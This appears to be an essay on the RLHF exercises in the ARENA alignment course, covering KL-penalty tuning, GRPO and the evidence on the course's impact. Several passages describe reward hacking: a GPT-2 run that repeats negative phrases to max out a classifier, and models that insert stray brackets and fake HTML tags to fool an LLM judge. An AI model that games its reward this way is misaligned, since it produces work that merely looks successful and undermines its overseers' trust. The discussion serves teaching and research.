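The film-review project, published in August 2025, trained GPT-2 to continue "This movie was really" with negative sentiment. The classifier gave the untrained model's completions an average score of about 0.2. The first comparison had six runs of 200 phases, and each phase was one rollout followed by 16 updates.

The base run used β = 2.5, an entropy coefficient of 0.002 and a clip range of 0.2. Four variants each changed one other setting: a shorter prompt, a sampling temperature of 2, a larger value coefficient or a longer learning-rate warm-up. The sixth run lowered β to 1.0 and raised the entropy coefficient to 0.01. Its average reward rose by about 0.65, compared with about 0.10 for each of the other five runs.

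It is tempting to credit the lower β, but two settings changed together. The formula helps to separate them. Expanding the penalty gives

$$-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,S[\pi_\theta] + \beta\sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)$$

so the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight β. Adding the separate bonus, the total weight on entropy fell from 2.502 to 1.010. The change in the entropy coefficient contributed 0.008 to that, and the change in β contributed 1.5. β is therefore the more likely cause.

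These appear to be single runs, and Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds could end at quite different KL values. Still, five runs with varied settings all gained about 0.10, so a gain of 0.65 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

The size of the gain also shows that this β isn't on the same scale as the formula's. If a fifth of GPT-2's completions are negative and each earns a reward of 1, the two-token table applies directly, and the ideal share of negative reviews at β = 1 is 40 per cent. The run reached about 85 per cent, probably because the code rescales rewards and advantages, which gives the reward more weight against the penalty. A β from one trainer therefore can't be copied into another without checking how each scales its rewards.

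Later runs used β = 0.5 and 0.75 with a wider clip range of 0.3. One run at 0.5 stopped after 90 phases and one at 0.75 after 147, because the average reward had stayed above 0.92. Their samples relied on the same few words. One sample from β = 0.75 scored 0.97 with lines such as "It's a terrible movie. It's horrible." The learner called this reward hacking and concluded that both penalties were too weak and that 1.0 had been better.

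The samples do look like reward hacking, but the evidence that β caused it is weaker:

- The clip range had changed since the run at β = 1.0, and the learner was varying the entropy coefficient in the same set of runs.
- The learner picked the samples by their reward instead of at random.
- The low-β runs reached higher rewards, so the comparison is between texts at different stages of optimisation.
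- A later run at β = 0.8, with a tighter limit on the size of each gradient step, produced text that the learner found more natural. A β below 1 is therefore not enough to cause the repetition.

The stopping rule was meant to end a run that had drifted too far, but the code compared the threshold with β times KL instead of KL itself. A threshold of 0.075 therefore allows an average of 0.075 nats per token at β = 1, 0.10 at β = 0.75 and 0.15 at β = 0.5. Lowering β loosened this limit as well as weakening the penalty. Logging the raw KL and testing it against the threshold fixes the problem.

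Some drift from GPT-2 is unavoidable. Raising the share of negative reviews from 20 to 90 per cent requires a KL divergence of at least 1.15 nats per completion, even if the model only produces GPT-2's own negative reviews more often, without changing them. Over 50 tokens, that is about 0.02 nats per token. If a run's KL divergence is several times larger, the model has changed more than the sentiment, and its samples are worth reading closely.

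### Adjusting β during the run

Because equal values of β led to unequal KL, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose a target KL and let the program adjust β to reach it:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

β grows when KL is above its target and shrinks when KL is below it. Each step changes β by at most 2 per cent, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The team aimed for a KL of 10 nats per 24-token continuation when training for positive sentiment and 6 nats when training for vivid description.

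The film-review project later added a similar controller. β fell to 0.76 by phase 46 and then climbed. Between phases 61 and 79, the average reward dropped to 0.49 and more of the reviews were positive. Some began with complaints and turned to praise after a sentence or two.

A rising β would have this effect, since it pulls the model back toward a GPT-2 that mostly praises films. But the value head's predictions also rose during the dip, so β may not be the only cause. The learner concluded that the controller gave better control of KL but didn't fully solve the problem. A fixed β is easier to interpret in a first run, while a controller is more useful for comparing several runs at the same distance from GPT-2.

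### When reasoning training drops the penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 don't use one. In his team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero in the final recipe. These recipes instead limit drift from the policy that generated the latest batch.

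Whether dropping the penalty is safe depends on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems. In one setup a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a language model judged whether the answer was right. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved:

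| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty only hindered training when the program scored the outputs. When the judge scored them, the larger model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than it started. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add stray brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give undeservedly high scores.

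Like the judge, the sentiment classifier is a learned scorer. The period counter is harder to classify. It is as exact as a program that checks sums, but unlike a correct sum, a page full of periods isn't what the developer wants. An exact reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary only if it also measures the right thing.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without its KL term when the only reward came at the end of an episode, as it does in the exercises. That term measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch, so the result supports limiting how far the model moves on each batch, which PPO's clipping already does. It provides little evidence on whether to keep the exercises' penalty, which measures distance from a frozen reference model.

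### What the penalty cannot prevent

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes too hard on an imperfect reward. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a policy against the smaller ones. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the stand-in's score followed

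$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps climbing.

Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the stand-in's peak score. At any given KL, the score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

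Newer results suggest that the KL penalty helps even when training is stopped early. Ackermann and colleagues used a learned reward model to train Qwen models to follow instructions, and stopped every run early. The 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat the reference answers in 44.2 per cent of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8 per cent with one, although the penalised runs had an extra setting, β, which the researchers tuned. Their own defence against reward hacking, which penalises large gradients instead of distance from the starting model, did better still, at 59.2 per cent.

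The formula for the ideal policy implies that if the reference model rates two outputs as equally likely, the reward alone determines which one the policy prefers, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out. Suppose GPT-2 finds "She lives in the U.S." and "She lives in America." equally likely. The first has one more period, so its reward is higher by 1, and at β = 1 the ideal policy makes it 2.7 times as likely as the second. A larger β shrinks that preference, but no choice of β reverses it.

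The KL penalty also can't correct a reward that is convenient but measures the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models, both with a KL penalty. One used a classifier of Amazon reviews as its reward, much like the classifier in the sentiment exercise, and the other learned from 5,000 human comparisons of its own continuations. When labellers were asked which continuation was more positive and happy, they preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77 per cent of the time.

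## What the exercises contribute to training alignment engineers

The exercises aim to teach a narrow skill, turning a PPO implementation that works on CartPole into a trainer for a language model. ARENA measures that skill by self-reported confidence. Before ARENA 8.0, the May 2026 intake, the 26 participants rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were in implementing RLHF given a ready-made PPO implementation. The average was 4.6 then and 8.5 on the last day, two weeks after the reinforcement learning week had ended.

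Confidence in building a PPO agent started much lower, at 2.9, and reached 7.6. The RLHF question takes PPO as given, which probably explains the higher starting point. The reports on the three earlier intakes have no RLHF figure, so the other rows of this table offer only indirect comparisons:

| Intake | Reinforcement learning overall | Building a PPO agent | Implementing RLHF | Estimated time to learn the week's content alone |
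|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 3.2 to 6.4 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.7 weeks |
| ARENA 6.0, September 2025 | 3.2 to 5.8 | Not reported | Not reported | 3.3 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0, January 2026 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 5.5 to 9.0 | Not reported | 3.0 weeks |
| ARENA 8.0, May 2026 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 2.9 to 7.6 | 4.6 to 8.5 | 3.3 weeks |

Participants ended up much more confident about the tasks they had practised than about reinforcement learning in general. This is plausible, since they had written only one trainer, working with a partner and with a teaching assistant available, and a week is too short to become an expert in the field.

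The time estimates cover the whole week, of which RLHF takes about a day, and they come from people who never tried the alternative. One participant in the May intake wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

Participants gave the reinforcement learning chapter weak ratings in 2023, before ARENA had learners write more from scratch. The 2026 scores don't prove that this change worked, because participants rated the material in 2023 but rated themselves in 2026. A better sign is that 8 of 26 people in May 2026 named reinforcement learning as their favourite part of the curriculum, up from 5 of 29 in January. Only interpretability ranked higher in May, although several people found the reinforcement learning lectures rushed.

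### What the ratings leave open

How accurately people rate themselves at the start depends on how well they know what they don't know. Some participants in September 2025 told ARENA that they had since realised how little they knew at the start, which would mean their first ratings were too high and the recorded gain too small. ARENA then began asking participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. In January 2026, roughly equal numbers thought they had overrated, underrated and correctly rated themselves. In May, most thought their first rating had been about right, a sizeable minority thought it had been too low, and only two thought it had been too high. If they were right, the May figures slightly exaggerate the gain.

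The intakes also differ. ARENA noticed that the January group included people who already knew some reinforcement learning, while the May group had many doctoral researchers from outside AI safety. From the January group to the May group, the gain in PPO confidence rose from 3.5 points to 4.7, but the final score fell from 9.0 to 7.6. These numbers could support the claim that the teaching got better or that it got worse.

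ARENA also has no control group, though it could probably recruit one. It rejected more than 500 of the 571 applications for its May intake, and people who narrowly missed a place could answer the same two surveys five weeks apart.

The most serious gap is that nobody checks the code. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to find a way to score the open-ended exercises, so that ARENA could assess learning without relying on self-reports. The 2026 impact reports still rely mainly on the two surveys. ARENA in 12 Weeks asks learners to submit passing tests, their CartPole learning curves with diagnostics, and the period-count run. These submissions provide evidence about the code, but it is incomplete, because a trainer with a misplaced index could still produce a rising reward curve.

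### Skills and careers are separate results

Six people in the May 2026 intake were due to start full-time AI safety jobs within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the person was at ARENA and its shared office. ARENA counts these two as "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had yet led to a job. In January, four people were in hiring processes and one of them credited the course. ARENA pointed out that most of the eight people who held offers at the end of the spring 2025 course had arrived with them.

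A job offer made before the course can't be a result of it, though the course may still help the person do the job. ARENA says people who already had offers came in 2025 mainly for this help.

Lovkush Agarwal, a former participant and teaching assistant, argues in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the course works mainly as a signal. Four graduates of ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford, went on to competitive research fellowships. Agarwal suspects that they would have had a very good chance anyway, since ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships all look for similar people. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that the ARBOx results could equally mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also mentioned an unpublished look at applicants on the margin of admission, which found that attending had an effect, but he conceded that signalling could explain this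 too.

None of these results isolates the effect of the RLHF exercises, because someone who gets a job after ARENA has spent about one day on them and several weeks on other activities, including lunches with people who make hiring decisions.

### How the content has followed practice

A learner who finishes the PPO trainer has built the method used in 2022, and the later parts of the notebook bring it closer to current practice. LoRA, covered in Section 2, freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank-8 correction, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

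GRPO, in Section 3, needs no value head because it gets each completion's advantage by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four completions contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 periods. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in a completion gets the same advantage. (A learner who calls PyTorch's `std` with its default setting will get ±1.22 instead, because it divides by $n-1$.)

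GRPO has no value head, so it avoids the noisy first batches in which an untrained one assigns credit to the wrong token. But it doesn't estimate which tokens deserved credit, and a group whose completions all score the same provides no learning signal from the reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, multiplying the rewards no longer weakens the KL penalty at a given β. Rewards of 0, 10, 10 and 20 give the same advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 2.

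David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote the newest material, on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Calvin University's class handout *Training from Rollouts* (2026) explains the appeal of RLVR by listing two weaknesses of human ratings. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a messy correct one, and every new subject needs fresh labels. Checking answers with a program avoids both problems, but it only works for questions with a checkable answer, so it can't measure tone or helpfulness. This is one reason to keep teaching RLHF, and Lambert notes that reasoning models trained with a great deal of RLVR are still trained with large amounts of RLHF.

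*How ARENA course material gets made* sets out the rule that exercises should cover an active area of research, with an exception for some reinforcement learning sections that lay groundwork. PPO on GPT-2 now fits the exception better than the rule. It is still good groundwork, because a GRPO trainer can keep the rollouts, the probability ratios, the clipping and the reference model, and drops only the value head and its targets.

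### Reuse outside the bootcamp

Far more people can use the notebooks than can attend the London bootcamp. ARENA in 12 Weeks covers PPO and RLHF in a single week, assigns only the first part of the RLHF notebook and tells learners not to start LoRA or GRPO. Its groups meet once a week for three to four hours, whereas bootcamp participants spend six or seven hours a day on pair programming. Cutting the later sections makes sense given the limited time, but it means these learners finish the course without studying GRPO, PPO's replacement.

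TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, uses the ARENA curriculum in a 14-week programme across Asia and the Pacific, with Saturday classes for people who work or study full time. TARA (2026) tracked 15 graduates from 2025 and found that nine had a fellowship or a role in AI safety within a year. This follow-up is longer than ARENA's last-day survey, but it still has no comparison group, and it measures the whole programme rather than the RLHF exercises alone.

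Other courses have covered less of the reinforcement learning material. Agarwal recalls that the second run of ARBOx spent two days on it before moving to projects.

*How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a guide by someone who took the bootcamp in 2025, recommends doing the RLHF day in full. Its author was less sure about the PPO day, where the explanation of generalized advantage estimation seemed weak, and suggested that learners might get much of the value by going straight to RLHF. The content has since changed, so that criticism may be out of date. But learners who skip the PPO day first encounter PPO while training a transformer, where it is much harder to see why a run has failed.

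### The skills also serve capabilities work

Someone who can write an RLHF trainer can use it to make a commercial model more useful. One reader commented under the report on the 2023 cohort, "Sounds like you successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". Capabilities researchers are people who make AI more powerful rather than safer.

McDougall replied that ARENA had selected strongly for people who already knew the alignment field and had advertised where such people would see it. Every participant had chosen a final project related to alignment, and the median participant put their chance of pursuing a career in technical safety above 70 per cent. All five full-time participants from the first cohort had gone on to work he was excited about.

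Another commenter pointed out that safety work is less stable and pays less, so people may end up in capabilities jobs they would rather not take, and that a graduate's job in the first year is weak evidence of their job in the third. McDougall said he would change his view if later check-ins found more than a trivial fraction of graduates in capabilities work. A participant from the 2023 cohort replied that they had a good chance of taking such a job the following year, after several months with partial funding or none. They still preferred alignment, considered ARENA's precautions reasonable, and thought the risk was unavoidable in any course that produces competent engineers.

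That last point seems right, and it limits what selection can do, because screening applicants for their intentions doesn't protect them from running out of money. The exercises themselves probably give AI companies very little, since OpenAI published work on fine-tuning GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty in 2019, and free libraries implement the method. The course adds trained engineers, so it would be useful to know where they work two or three years later, but ARENA's impact reports record their plans on the last day of the course.

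### The course teaches little about how to align a model

*How to work through the ARENA program on your own* describes it as surprising that the course contained almost nothing on how to align AI systems, apart from the policy optimisation stage of RLHF. An exercise on learning a reward model from human preferences existed only as bonus material and was not very polished.

A commenter replied that people can learn the ideas in an introductory course and come to ARENA for the skills. This is reasonable if participants have already taken such a course. Many probably have, because ARENA selects for engagement with AI safety.

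The curriculum has also changed since that complaint. In 2026 ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, with exercises on topics like emergent misalignment, and taught new material on AI control, the study of how to get safe work from models that may not be trustworthy. Participants in May still asked for material on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

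The objection is stronger for the RLHF exercises. Learners spend most of their time on the optimiser and take the reward as given, although the choice of reward determines what the model becomes. The period-count run vividly shows how a careless reward goes wrong, but it doesn't teach learners how to write a better one.

### Research sprints might teach more

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Agarwal proposes making the notebooks an entry requirement and spending the four weeks on short research projects, including one on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, with tests that check for a right answer, while research involves deciding what to run, setting up the machines and working out what a confusing result means. Agarwal adds that participants mostly use the hyperparameters they are given, and don't have time to tune them or learn how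 to tell whether a bad setting caused a failed run.

This criticism applies directly to RLHF, where much depends on β, the learning rates and the scale of the reward. One former participant went further in the comments, writing that most of the value could fit into a week on transformers and parts of interpretability, and that solving the exercises had not noticeably improved their research. They most valued the confidence, friendships and contact with researchers.

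Hindmarch accepted that sprints would probably be more effective for people who had already done the notebooks, but he doubted that many such people exist, because most struggle to get through the material alone. Research programmes are also more common than programmes that teach the underlying skills. An ARBOx organiser agreed, and wanted sprints to follow ARENA rather than replace it. ARBOx participants rated the statement that the course helped them develop technical skills 9.15 out of 10 on average, well above statements about the course's value as a signal. These ratings are also self-reported, as the organiser acknowledged.

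Agarwal and Hindmarch agreed that the comparison they cared about, four weeks of exercises against four weeks of sprints, is hard to measure. The RLHF exercises allow a compromise that takes little extra work, because the two period-count runs, with and without the penalty, already form a small experiment. Asking learners to choose β themselves, repeat the runs with several seeds and defend a conclusion would give them practice in much of what Agarwal finds missing.

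### AI now writes much of the code

AI systems now write much of the code at leading labs, which weakens the case for spending a day typing out a trainer. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, describes a growing consensus that language models have gone from "sometimes useful" to "often fully autonomous", especially in software engineering. The former participant who preferred sprints concluded that coding agents can handle most of the details that fill ARENA's notebooks. Participants in May 2026 seem to feel this shift too, since agentic coding workflows were among the topics they most often asked ARENA to add.

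The best reply is that trainers can have silent bugs, as Lambert warns. Even if an agent wrote the trainer, somebody still has to know that the KL should be zero on the first minibatch and be suspicious when it isn't.

But this argument supports understanding the trainer, and writing it by hand is only one way to understand it. Agents can also look for bugs, and no published evidence shows that people who have written a trainer are better at catching an agent's mistakes. A comment under the self-study guide reasonably suggests letting a model handle chores such as logging and plotting so that people can spend their time on the core code. ARENA could also give learners an agent-written trainer with a few silent faults planted in it, then count how many they find.
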